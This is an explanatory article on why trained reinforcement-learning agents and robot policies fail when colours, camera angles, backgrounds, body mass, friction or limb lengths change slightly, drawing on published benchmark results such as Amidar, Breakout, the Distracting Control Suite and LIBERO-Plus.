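# Why reinforcement-learning agents fail when their environment changes slightly, and what counts as the same task

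## What a trained policy is and what can change around it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Such agents have outscored expert human players at video games, but many fail when their environment changes slightly. In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the player earns points by tracing the line segments of a grid. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) filled in one segment before play began and changed nothing else. Their trained agent then collected about a tenth of its normal reward, although the altered board was, if anything, closer to completion.

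### The environment as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple of five parts:

$$M = (S, A, R, T, p)$$

*S* is the set of possible states and *A* the set of actions. *T*(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and *R*(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. An episode is one run from start to finish, and *p* is the distribution of its first state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

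Two standard environments illustrate these parts. One is the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and the other is a two-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Most of the details come from their reference pages, the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* and *Walker2D*.

| Part | Breakout | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| State | The console's memory, 128 bytes | Positions and velocities of the torso and joints, 18 numbers |
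| Actions | Do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), right, left | Six torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1 |
| Transitions | The game program: how the ball flies and bounces, and which bricks vanish | The physics engine, with the robot's limb lengths, masses and foot friction |
| Reward | Points for each brick, depending on its colour | 1 per step for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a small charge for large torques |
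| Starting state | A full wall, five lives, the ball not yet in play | Standing, with random noise of at most 0.005 on each position and velocity |

An agent seldom receives the full state. It receives an observation, which an observation function produces from the state. If the observation leaves out information about the state, the environment is a partially observable MDP. In Breakout the observation is the screen image, and a single image cannot show which way the ball is moving. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) therefore fed their network the last four images at once, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Four images are usually enough for Atari. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) says that researchers had examined 49 games and found none that was still partially observable with four frames.

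The robot receives 17 numbers, which give its positions and velocities but not the distance it has travelled. They don't include mass, limb length or friction, so a robot on a slippery floor can receive exactly the same first observation as one on a rough floor. The difference shows up only in the effects of the robot's own movements.

### How training fixes the policy

A policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Training aims at a high return, the total reward of an episode, usually with a discount γ on later rewards:

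$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now. Without a discount, a robot that only stands upright for the standard 1,000 steps (8 simulated seconds) earns a return of about 1,000, and one that also moves forward at one metre per second earns about 2,000.

The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues reaches a policy indirectly. A neural network with weights θ estimates Q(s, a; θ), the return to expect after taking action a in situation s, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Training repeats a short loop. The agent plays, at first at random and later with one random action in ten, and stores every step in a memory. The procedure then draws 32 stored steps and computes a target for each one,

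$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^{-})$$

where θ⁻ stands for an earlier copy of the weights. It then shifts θ a little so as to shrink the squared difference between y and the network's estimate. In words, the value of an action should equal the reward it brought plus the value of the best action available next. Mnih and colleagues ran this loop for 10 million frames. Other algorithms push the policy itself toward higher return, but they too learn only from steps that the agent took in the training environment.

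After training, researchers normally freeze the weights and measure the return, so the network stays the same however badly the agent plays. Its estimates of the return give no warning either. Witty and colleagues compared their network's estimates with the returns the agent obtained. In the normal game the errors were small and scattered around zero, but in situations outside the agent's usual play the estimates were always too high.

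### What can change

One convenient way to sort changes is by the part of the MDP they affect. In Kirk and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, weather and lighting change the observation function, a new road surface changes the transitions, a new destination changes the reward, and a new town changes the starting state.

The agent's own body belongs under transitions, because a policy for the walking robot outputs torques, and what a torque does to a leg depends on how long and heavy the leg is. The Farama Foundation's version history for the robot contains an accidental example. In versions 2 to 4, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 5 gave both feet 1.9, so the right foot slides less and needs more force to move. Version 5 also corrected a fault in the reward, which had given the bonus for staying upright even to robots that had fallen. Moving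 a policy from version 4 to version 5 therefore changes both the transitions and the reward, although the robot keeps the same name and the same six torques.

Witty's filled-in segment is a change of starting state. The rules of Amidar stayed as they were, and an agent that kept playing could later arrive at positions it knew from training. It often did not get that far. When Witty and colleagues filled one to four segments, or started the player on a random tile, the agent mostly stood still, and many episodes ended before it had traced a single line. One might suspect that the altered games were simply harder. To check, the team trained fresh agents directly on each alteration, and these reached 77% of the normal reward with segments filled in and 90% with random starting tiles. So most of the loss came from what the original agent had learned, at least for these two changes. (With enemies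 removed from the board, even the fresh agent reached only 14%, so that comparison settles nothing.)

The visible size of a change is a poor guide to which part of the environment it affects. A new background colour alters nearly every pixel without changing how the game works. Raising the Breakout paddle by a few pixels is hardly visible, yet it changes where and when the ball bounces. *Schema Networks* (2017) tested A3C, a standard learning algorithm, with the raised paddle after training it only on the normal layout. A3C averaged 0.60 points per episode, with a standard deviation of about 20. The experiment gives no A3C score for the normal layout, so the size of the drop is unknown. A different method, which learned a model of the game's objects and used it to plan, averaged 41 with the raised paddle.

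All of these changes could happen without an attacker. A separate literature studies adversarial perturbations, which *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as worst-case changes to the observations. In that work, an attacker searches for the change that most damages a particular policy. Witty and colleagues note that they did not select their own changes to do damage, and that they altered the game's actual state, not just the agent's view of it. A policy that fails under attack may still cope with every change it is likely to meet. Failing because one line is already coloured in is a more ordinary problem, since no one had to search for a change that would cause it.

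### Zero-shot transfer, fine-tuning and adaptation

In zero-shot transfer, a policy is tested in a new environment with no further training and no prior data from that environment. Fine-tuning resumes training in the new environment, changing the policy's weights before it is scored. Fine-tuning does not always work. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), an agent that scored over 400 on Breakout scored at most 3 on altered versions, and fine-tuning it on those versions also failed.

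Adaptation is a change in an agent's behaviour during use, in response to what it encounters. It can happen through further learning, but also with frozen weights if the network has a memory, and the terms get confusing in this second case. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested a method with such a memory, RL². Its network takes in the latest action and reward along with the current state, and updates an internal summary at each step, so the same weights can produce different behaviour on a heavy robot and a light one. Packer and colleagues gave it two episodes in each test environment and scored only the second, so it had a whole episode to gather information about the environment before being scored. Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot lets a policy use only what has happened so far in the episode under test, so they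 would count the first episode as zero-shot but not the second.

The distinction also matters in theory. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) distinguish the problem of finding one policy that does well on average over many environments from that of finding a procedure that masters a new environment after a few trials in it. Finding such a procedure does not show that any single policy would have done well on average over those environments.

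### The generalisation gap

To put a number on the loss, researchers average the return over a set of training environments and over a set of test environments (in the formal treatment, two subsets of a contextual MDP) and subtract:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average training return} - \text{average test return}$$

Suppose policy A averages 100 points on the training levels of a game and 70 on new levels, a gap of 30. Policy B averages 60 and 55, a gap of 5. Policy C presses buttons at random and averages 2 on both, a gap of zero. Ranking the policies by gap alone would put C first, even though it scores the fewest points on new levels. A is the best choice if the goal is to score points on new levels, while B might suit someone who mostly needs test scores to be close to training scores.

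Packer and colleagues found a case similar to policy C. They measured the share of episodes in which an agent reached its goal, averaged over six control tasks. The standard algorithm PPO succeeded in 78% of episodes in the fixed training environment and 48% under unfamiliar physical conditions. EPOpt, a scheme built to withstand variation, succeeded in only 2.5% and 2.4% when used on top of the algorithm A2C. Its success rate barely fell because it was already close to zero in the training environment. (Their figure for unfamiliar conditions combines three pairings of training and test ranges, so the difference is not exactly the gap above, but it can mislead in the same way.) Kirk and colleagues accordingly recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

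### Why standard benchmarks hid the problem

If a policy is tested in the same environment it was trained in, the gap is zero by construction. For years that was the normal test. Kirk and colleagues note that the Atari and MuJoCo benchmarks work this way, whereas researchers in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, routinely keep test examples separate from training examples.

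The usual way of reporting Atari results made scores look like general competence. The human-normalised score places an agent on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1:

$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

On Breakout, Mnih and colleagues reported scores of 168 for DQN, 31 for an expert human who had played for around two hours, and 1.2 for random play. Subtracting the random score from the other two gives 166.8 / 29.8, or about 560% of the human level. The same calculation gives about 6% on Seaquest, a submarine game. Both percentages come from unmodified games, so they don't measure how well DQN or the human would play if, for example, Breakout's paddle were moved.

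An agent may not need to look at the screen to score highly. Atari games are deterministic, so according to the Farama Foundation documentation, an agent could in principle do very well by memorising one good sequence of actions. Mnih and colleagues partly guarded against this by making 5% of the agent's actions random during evaluation, and they argued that the agent therefore had to generalise across many situations. Random actions do lead to unfamiliar positions, but only to ones the game can produce under its ordinary rules. The same is true of the current default version of Breakout, which repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25.

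Packer and colleagues credit Whiteson and colleagues with proposing in 2011 that researchers train and test agents on several environments drawn from a distribution. The Atari benchmark later gained selectable modes and difficulties, which Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* calls "a whole range of new environments". Breakout alone has 24 combinations, and HackAtari, a later collection, adds altered games. The protocol for Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, separates training from testing by training the agent on 200 levels and testing it on the full range.

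Separate test sets have made the failure easier to measure without removing it. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) still describes agents that perform well in their training environments but often struggle in similar ones they haven't seen. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises using separate distributions for training, validation and final testing, and holding back whole scenarios as well as random seeds. For a controller of a communications network, those scenarios could be days of high load or failed links. *Building2Building* (2026) cautions that most benchmarks for generalisation are still video games or robot tasks, and that researchers who have used them repeatedly for years may be fitting their methods to them too.

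## Changes of colour, background and camera angle

A new background or camera angle changes only the observation function. The ball still bounces and the joints still turn as they did during training. A person could usually continue the task, but a trained network often fails because of how it computes actions from pixels.

### From pixels to an action

In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) tested agents that control simulated bodies from camera images. The agents use a network with a typical design. It receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. The first layer slides 32 filters over the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the 3-by-3 patch beneath it by its own weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. This produces 32 maps, each recording where one local pattern occurs. Three more layers do the same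 to the maps from the layer before.

For an 84-by-84-pixel image with nothing added at the borders, the last of these layers produces 32 maps of 35 by 35, or 39,200 numbers. A dense layer reduces these to 50 weighted sums, each with a separate weight for every position on every map. The network rescales the 50 sums together and squashes each into the range from −1 to 1. A few more layers turn these 50 features into motor commands.

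Suppose one filter has weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, so it responds where the picture goes from dark to bright. A limb of brightness 0.8 stands against a backdrop of 0.2. At the limb's left edge the filter gives 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8. Repainting the limb to 0.6 lowers the response to 1.2. Repainting it to 0.1, darker than the backdrop, gives −0.3, which the network sets to zero. The limb hasn't moved, but this filter no longer detects its edge. A filter with the opposite signs responds instead, so every later layer receives different numbers.

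A new background does damage in another way, through weights that training never changed. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, so if a filter never responded in some empty corner of the picture, the dense layer's weights for that filter and corner still have their random starting values. If a patterned wall then appears there, those weights feed the pattern into the 50 features. Because the network rescales the features together, a large disturbance in a few of them also shrinks the rest.

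Moving the camera shifts the limb to another part of the image. The filters still respond to it, since they apply the same weights everywhere, but the dense layer then multiplies their outputs by the weights for a different position. If the camera also tilts, the edges change direction and other filters respond.

The training return does not discourage any of this. If the body always has the same colour, a network that relies on the colour and one that relies only on the shape can choose the same actions and collect the same return.

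### Breakout with a rectangle in the background

The altered Breakout games in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, on which a trained agent scored at most 3 points, differed from the original only in their backgrounds. Shani Gamrian and Yoav Goldberg made four versions. One had an extra rectangle the size of a brick, another a square that jumped between three places every 1,000 steps, and the others had green lines or diagonals behind the play. The network took in a single grey image, so even the green lines reached it as shades of grey. (HackAtari's altered games include changes of colour as well.)

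Gamrian and Goldberg then compared fine-tuning with starting again. They resumed training on the altered games for 60 million frames per run, varying which layers they froze or reset to random values. The fine-tuned networks needed at least as much training as new ones. On the version with the extra rectangle, new networks reliably passed 300 points, while fine-tuned ones struggled to pass 200 in the same time and varied widely from run to run. Gamrian and Goldberg attributed this to overfitting. The experiment doesn't rule out other causes, such as trained agents trying fewer new actions than untrained ones.

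A further test showed that the policy could still play and had failed only at reading the altered images. The team froze the original policy and placed a second network in front of it, which redrew each altered image in the style of the normal game. This translator had learned from two unpaired sets of images, one in each style, and was trained so that translating an image into the other style and back would reproduce it. With translated images, the same policy scored between 300 and 362 on the four altered versions, against 302 in the normal game. The team chose among versions of the translator by the game score they produced, which inflates these results, but not by enough to explain a rise from 3 points to 300. The policy reached these scores even though some translated images lost the ball or smudged the bricks.

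The same pattern appeared in Road Fighter, a Nintendo driving game. An agent that scored over 10,000 on the first level scored 0 on each of the next three, which have different scenery and road widths. Translation raised those scores to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. Part of the shortfall came from colour. Some brightly coloured cars are worth 1,000 points when collected, but the translator painted them red like ordinary traffic, so the agent steered around them. A policy that ignored colour would make the same mistake. An agent trained on a game whose colours never vary has little evidence about which colours matter.

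### How much change it takes

Four altered backgrounds can't show how large a change has to be before a policy fails. Stone and colleagues built a graded test from six tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that includes a two-legged walker and a pole balanced on a cart. They left the physics alone and varied three parts of the picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

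- Colour: every body's red, green and blue values could move by up to the chosen strength.
- Camera: at full strength it could swing up to 90 degrees around or above the scene, roll by as much, and move to between half and two and a half times its normal distance.
- Background: frames from 60 videos replaced the plain backdrop or blended with it.

Each change could stay fixed during an episode or drift from frame to frame. After 500,000 training steps on the plain scenes, the four best methods, all trained on randomly cropped images, averaged between 801 and 836 points out of 1,000. The top methods lost half their score at a colour strength of 0.6, a camera strength of 0.2 (turns of up to 18 degrees), or a background strength below 0.1, when more than nine-tenths of the backdrop was still the original. Drifting changes did about as much harm as fixed ones.

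The three scales have no common unit, so these figures don't strictly rank the changes. But a colour shift of 0.6 is drastic and a background blended in at under a tenth is faint, so the choice of scale is unlikely to explain the agents' trouble with backgrounds.

Training agents with these changes helped them most with new backgrounds, less with new camera positions, and hardly at all with new colours. As the number of background videos used in training grew, agents' scores on those videos fell, while their scores on 30 unseen videos rose and then levelled off.

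Combining the changes lowered scores more than expected from their separate effects. One method, QT-Opt with random cropping, kept 80% of its score with a slightly drifting camera, 97% with slight colour changes and 87% with four video backgrounds. If these effects multiplied, it would have kept 68% with all three at once, but it kept 42%. With the camera and colour strengths doubled to 0.2 and eight videos instead of four, it averaged 103 points, barely more than agents whose camera faced backwards. Scores on plain scenes also didn't predict which methods would do well with the changes. QT-Opt and another algorithm, SAC, had scored about the same there, but with mild fixed changes QT-Opt averaged 317 and SAC 182.

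### Robot arms in 2025 and 2026

Robotics researchers have since run similar tests on vision-language-action models, networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Most of these models learn by imitation, meaning that training adjusts the network to reproduce recorded demonstrations, without a reward, as described by Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* and Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Results for them are therefore only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. The argument about colour still applies, because when the scene never changes, copying demonstrations does no more than a reward would to train the network to ignore it.

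*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, on which several models succeed about 95% of the time. It varies seven factors: camera, lighting, background textures, image noise, the layout of objects, the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. Some models fell from around 95% to below 30% when the camera or the starting pose changed. For example, π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a changed camera and to 6.6% with a changed starting pose. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open model OpenVLA, was among the models that did better. Its success rate fell from 97.1% to 59.7% with a changed camera and to 37.2% with a changed starting pose, but only to 85.8% with new lighting and 92.4% with new backgrounds.

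Some of the changes are modest, which is how Fei and colleagues describe all of them. Others move the camera to twice its normal distance or swing it around the scene within a range of 15 to 75 degrees.

Much of OpenVLA-OFT's resilience comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist. A version without it succeeded in only 16.8% of attempts when the main camera changed. The test moves only the main camera, so a model with a wrist camera still has one familiar view. The wrist view also helps with lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. Under lighting changes alone, the success rates of three models with only the main view, OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, fell by 50 to 72 percentage points.

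RIPT-VLA is the only one of these models trained with reinforcement learning after imitation. The extra training did not improve its results. It scored 58.3% with a changed camera, 87.9% with changed lighting and 90.4% with changed backgrounds, each within about two points of OpenVLA-OFT's score. One model is not enough for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this result if the reward, like the demonstrations, came from scenes that never varied.

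Later models have improved unevenly. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* reports on a model called MCF-Proto, and *ΔWAM* (2026) compares many recent systems. Some of these, including Cosmos Policy, Fast-WAM and ΔWAM, are world-action models, which learn to predict future camera images as well as actions. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. Fei and colleagues' figures differ slightly from those above because they come from the final set of 10,030 tasks.

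| Model | Unaltered | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Starting pose | Layout | Instruction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four LIBERO task groups | 97.6 | 55.6 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 78.6 | 21.7 | 68.7 | 81.0 | Fei and colleagues |
| The same, fine-tuned on varied scenes | – | 92.8 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 89.3 | 30.3 | 77.6 | 85.8 | Fei and colleagues |
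| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 55.2 | 88.4 | 91.6 | 73.5 | 31.2 | 74.2 | 77.6 | Fei and colleagues |
| MCF-Proto | 97.7 | 69.7 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 84.0 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 80.1 | Yang and colleagues |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 23.4 | 88.2 | 96.0 | 62.7 | 89.7 | 71.8 | 75.7 | *ΔWAM* |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 89.7 | 77.5 | 85.7 | 85.6 | *ΔWAM* |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 75.8 | 96.5 | 88.9 | 92.7 | 63.3 | 82.2 | 81.7 | *ΔWAM* |
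| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 16.4 | 78.2 | 53.7 | 37.7 | 44.5 | 60.7 | 68.9 | *ΔWAM* |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 58.4 | 91.2 | *ΔWAM* |

The model in the second row had clearly seen varied scenes, because Fei and colleagues fine-tuned it on more than 20,000 successful runs generated with the same kinds of variation as the test. The comparison in *ΔWAM* does not mark which of its models had such training, which could greatly affect their scores. It lists π0 twice with a changed camera, at 13.8% and, in a rerun, at 61.0%. A high score in the lower rows may therefore reflect a better design or just more varied data.

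The overall ranking also depends on how the results are averaged. *ΔWAM* reports that its own model passed 87.8% of all tests, against 85.7% for π0.5. Giving each of the seven factors equal weight puts π0.5 ahead, with 86.5% against 83.4%.

Scores on unaltered tasks reveal very little about how an agent will perform when those tasks are altered. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training the same Fast-WAM network. When trained only to copy actions, it completed 95.3% of normal LIBERO tasks and 45.6% of a sample of 1,506 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus. When also trained to predict a compressed encoding of later camera frames, it completed 98.2% and 64.5%. The difference between the two training methods was about 3 percentage points on the normal tasks and about 19 on the altered ones.

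### Why camera shifts are often harder

Every model in the table scores lower with a changed camera than with changed lighting or backgrounds. The same is true of all six models that *ΔWAM* lists on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar test with two-armed robots. The ΔWAM model completes 91% of those tasks with new lighting, 91% with new backgrounds and 19% with a moved camera.

These comparisons depend on how far the experimenters moved the camera or dimmed the lamp. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly checks this by applying each change at three strengths. It turned the camera by at most 5, 10 or 15 degrees and moved it by at most 1, 3 or 5 centimetres.

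| Model | Unaltered | Camera, mild → strong | Brightness, mild → strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 68.5 → 31.5 | 74.0 → 74.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 63.0 → 29.0 | 62.0 → 61.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 58.5 → 29.5 | 68.5 → 65.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 66.5 → 49.5 | 62.5 → 66.5 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 46.0 → 24.5 | 56.0 → 45.0 |

The way scores change as the alterations get stronger is more informative than the scores themselves. Even the mildest change in brightness lowers all five models' scores by more than 20 points, but for most of them a much stronger change lowers scores only a little further. Very light image compression also lowers π0.5's score to 74.5%, so part of the drop probably comes from something common to all the altered runs. With camera shifts, in contrast, scores keep falling as the shift grows. The scores also differ from those in LIBERO-Plus, where π0.5 completed 75.4%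 of tasks although the camera often moved much further. Its score evidently depends on the test set-up and the trained version as well as on the size of the shift.

Geometry explains why camera shifts would be harder. When a lamp or a wall changes, the object stays at the same place in the image and the right movement for that place stays the same. The network only has to find the object. When the camera moves, the right movement for each place in the image changes. In a simple camera model, an object at sideways distance *X* and depth *Z* appears at

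$$u = \frac{fX}{Z}$$

where *f* is a constant of the lens. Take an object one metre straight ahead, so that it appears in the centre of the image. Turn the camera by 5 degrees and the object appears off-centre by *f* tan 5°. A policy that still applies the old rule reads this as a sideways distance of tan 5° × 1 metre and reaches almost 9 centimetres to one side. At 10 degrees the error is nearly 18 centimetres. Finding the object perfectly would not help. The policy would have to work out from the rest of the picture, such as the table's edge or the robot's own arm, that the camera had turned, and correct for it.

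Some of Fei and colleagues' results fit this account. Several models performed well when extra objects appeared on the table, but did much worse when the target object itself had moved. These models seem to have learned where to reach in a particular scene more than how to reach for an object in any position. Yang and colleagues make a similar argument about the link between perception and action, and changed only the last stage of their model to address it. MCF-Proto predicts a rotation from the image, plans its movement in the rotated frame, and then converts the movement back to fixed coordinates. It beats OpenVLA-OFT's original results by 10 points when the camera changes and by 29 when the starting pose changes. The camera gain may be smaller because the rotation is also predicted from the image, so moving the camera can make that prediction less accurate.

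Training on varied scenes can reduce this difficulty. After such fine-tuning, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, close to its scores for lighting and backgrounds. Its success rate with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

Changes of lighting and background can also cause failures outside simulation. In *ΔWAM*, a real robot arm had to move ingredients in a specified order and was scored on how much of the task it completed. π0.5 averaged 0.73 under normal conditions, but only 0.10 under green light and 0.10 with a new tabletop background, though there were only three trials of each change. LIBERO-Plus tints objects with coloured lamps but never repaints the object to be grasped, although Tsagkas and colleagues, citing earlier studies, report that a change of object colour can make a trained policy fail completely.

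## Changes of body size, mass and friction

A longer leg, a heavier torso or a slippery floor changes a robot's transitions, so the same torque applied in the same position leads to a different next state than it did in training. A new camera angle, by contrast, changes the images the robot receives but not how its motors move its limbs.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a robot learns to walk on legs of one length and then gets legs that are 10% longer. If it starts in the usual pose, its joint angles and velocities match those from training, so the policy outputs the usual torques. The longer legs are harder to swing, so after the first step they are slightly behind their usual position, and the next observation includes this lag. The policy may correct it, since small disturbances also happen during training (the standard walker starts every episode with a little random noise). If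 the correction is too weak, the lag grows and the robot reaches positions that rarely or never came up in training. The network's outputs in these positions are a by-product of what it learned in others, and they may push the robot further off course until it falls. Unfamiliar positions can cause trouble even when the physics stays the same, as the LIBERO-Plus tests with new starting poses showed.

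Whether an error shrinks or grows can depend on a narrow margin. As an illustration, take a 1 kg weight on top of a light rod 1 metre long, which pivots at its base. A motor at the pivot has to keep the rod upright. When the rod leans by a small angle θ, gravity tips it further with a torque of *mgl*θ, where *m* is the mass, *l* the length and *g* the strength of gravity, 9.8. The motor pushes back with a torque of *k*θ, where *k* is called the gain, and some damping *c* resists any movement:

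$$m l^2 \ddot{\theta} = (mgl - k)\,\theta - c\,\dot{\theta}$$

Here θ̇ is the speed at which the lean changes and θ̈ is its acceleration. If *k* is larger than *mgl*, the bracket is negative and the rod returns to upright. If *k* is smaller, any lean produces a torque that increases it. For this rod, the threshold for *k* is 1 × 9.8 × 1 = 9.8.

A gain of 10.3 therefore works, but it fails with a rod of 1.1 metres, which raises the threshold to 10.78. With damping of 1, a small lean of the longer rod doubles about every two seconds. At larger leans, gravity's torque grows more slowly than the angle, so a strong enough motor would eventually hold the rod at about 30 degrees from upright, while a weaker one would let it fall. A gain of 15 keeps both rods upright.

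The two gains would look the same in the training results. With the same damping, swings on the 1-metre rod shrink by half every 1.4 seconds at a gain of either 10.3 or 15. If the reward were one point for every step near upright, both controllers would earn the same return after a small disturbance, although the first gain is 5% above the threshold and the second is 53% above it.

This controller follows the same simple rule at every angle, so it can fail without encountering anything unfamiliar. A neural network can likewise have too small a margin, and it can also produce poor torques once the error moves the robot into new positions.

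### Policies trained on one torso mass

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) found in *EPOpt* that agents controlling a simulated hopper tolerated only small changes. The hopper is a one-legged robot with three joints that moves in a vertical plane. Its rewards follow the same pattern as the walking robot's, and an episode ends early if it falls.

The team trained three policies for the hopper, with torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, and then tested each on a range of masses without further training. Even slightly different masses made the policies unstable, and the hopper fell over when it tried to move forward.

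Another policy, trained on many masses centred on 6, succeeded at almost every mass in the test, with almost no loss of performance at any of them. It had the same kind of network and received no information about the mass. A single policy could therefore handle such different bodies, but training on one mass had not found such a policy.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also varied the hopper's torso mass, ground friction, foot-joint damping and joint inertia together. A policy trained only on the average values had a mean return of 1,710 over a grid of combinations. A quarter of its returns were 646 or lower, below the roughly 1,000 that a hopper would get by standing still for the whole episode. A policy trained on varied combinations had a mean return of 3,063. A return above 2,500 generally meant that the hopper moved forward for the full episode without falling.

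### Inside and outside the training range

The six control tasks of Packer and colleagues allow a similar comparison. Each task had a fixed version with standard physics, a random version that drew new physical values for each episode, and an extreme version that drew values from above or below the random version's range. For the hopper, the random version varied torso density by up to 25%, motor power by up to 20%, and friction between 0.5 and 1.1, with 0.8 as the standard value. The extreme version varied density by up to 50% and took friction as low as 0.2 or as high as 1.4.

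The hopper and the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, succeeded if they travelled 20 metres. The other tasks were to balance a pole on a cart (CartPole), push a car up a hill (MountainCar), swing up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot) and keep a single pendulum upright (Pendulum). The table gives the percentage of successful episodes for A2C and PPO, both using simple networks without memory.

| Task | A2C: fixed physics | A2C: within range | A2C: outside range | PPO: fixed physics | PPO: within range | PPO: outside range |
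|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| MountainCar | 80 | 84 | 90 | 100 | 84 | 90 |
| Acrobot | 89 | 73 | 67 | 87 | 73 | 65 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 85 | 92 | 41 | 97 | 95 | 39 |
| Hopper | 15 | 11 | 2 | 86 | 40 | 10 |

The middle column for each algorithm gives results for policies both trained and tested on the random version. PPO's success rate on the hopper was 40% even after training with varied bodies, so this training alone did not solve the problem. The same training worked well on the half-cheetah, with 95% success.

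The "outside range" figures combine success rates from three tests: training on fixed physics and testing on random, training on fixed and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme. Packer and colleagues took the geometric mean of the three rates, which is the cube root of their product. One very low rate pulls this mean down sharply. For instance, rates of 50%, 20% and 1% have a geometric mean of 10%, while their ordinary average is about 24%. The hopper's 10% therefore doesn't mean that PPO failed nine times out of ten in each test.

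The pendulum is a counterexample, because A2C kept a score of 90% even in the extreme version, which changed the pendulum's length and mass by up to 50% in either direction. Its policy evidently had a wide margin, like the controller with a gain of 15, although its training gave no extra reward for one. Training on a single body can produce a robust policy, but it doesn't reliably do so.

Oddly, both algorithms score higher on MountainCar outside the training range than within it. Packer and colleagues traced this to extreme settings that make the task easy. For example, a strong push gets a light car up the hill in a few steps. Unfamiliar values can make a task easier or harder, so their distance from the training values doesn't by itself predict the drop in score. The sizes of the drops also partly reflect the ranges, which differ from task to task. The team chose these ranges by hand so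 that policies trained on fixed physics would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

Videos of the half-cheetah suggest what a wider margin might look like in a running robot. Agents trained with varied physics leaned forward and, in the more extreme settings, took shorter, stiffer strides. They ran more slowly but could recover after landing on their faces. Packer and colleagues think a longer stride would have made the robot more likely to fall in difficult conditions. An agent that trains on a single body never falls because of the long stride, so a reward for speed favours that gait even though it is more fragile.

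### Longer and thicker limbs

Changing a robot's mass or friction does not change its shape. In *DMAP*, Chiappa, Marin Vargas and Mathis (2022) changed the shape itself by varying the length and thickness of body parts in four simulated robots. Their four-legged ant had nine adjustable measurements: the thickness of the torso and the length and thickness of each leg. At the start of every training episode, each measurement changed by a random amount of up to 10%. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tested the policies on 100 new bodies at each of several levels of variation.

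The study compared a plain policy with one that also received the exact measurements of the robot's body. The plain policy's inputs included joint angles, speeds and foot contacts, but no direct measurement of limb size. The table shows mean returns for policies trained with changes of up to 10%.

| Robot and policy | Up to 10% | Up to 30% | Up to 50% | Up to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, plain | 2,164 | 1,034 | 572 | 169 |
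| Ant, given measurements | 2,148 | 1,078 | 598 | 154 |
| Half-cheetah, plain | 1,633 | 825 | 208 | −225 |
| Half-cheetah, given measurements | 2,203 | 966 | 100 | −375 |
| Walker, plain | 1,909 | 900 | 354 | 165 |
| Walker, given measurements | 1,780 | 622 | 226 | 106 |
| Hopper, plain | 1,807 | 760 | 303 | 188 |
| Hopper, given measurements | 1,859 | 947 | 417 | 219 |

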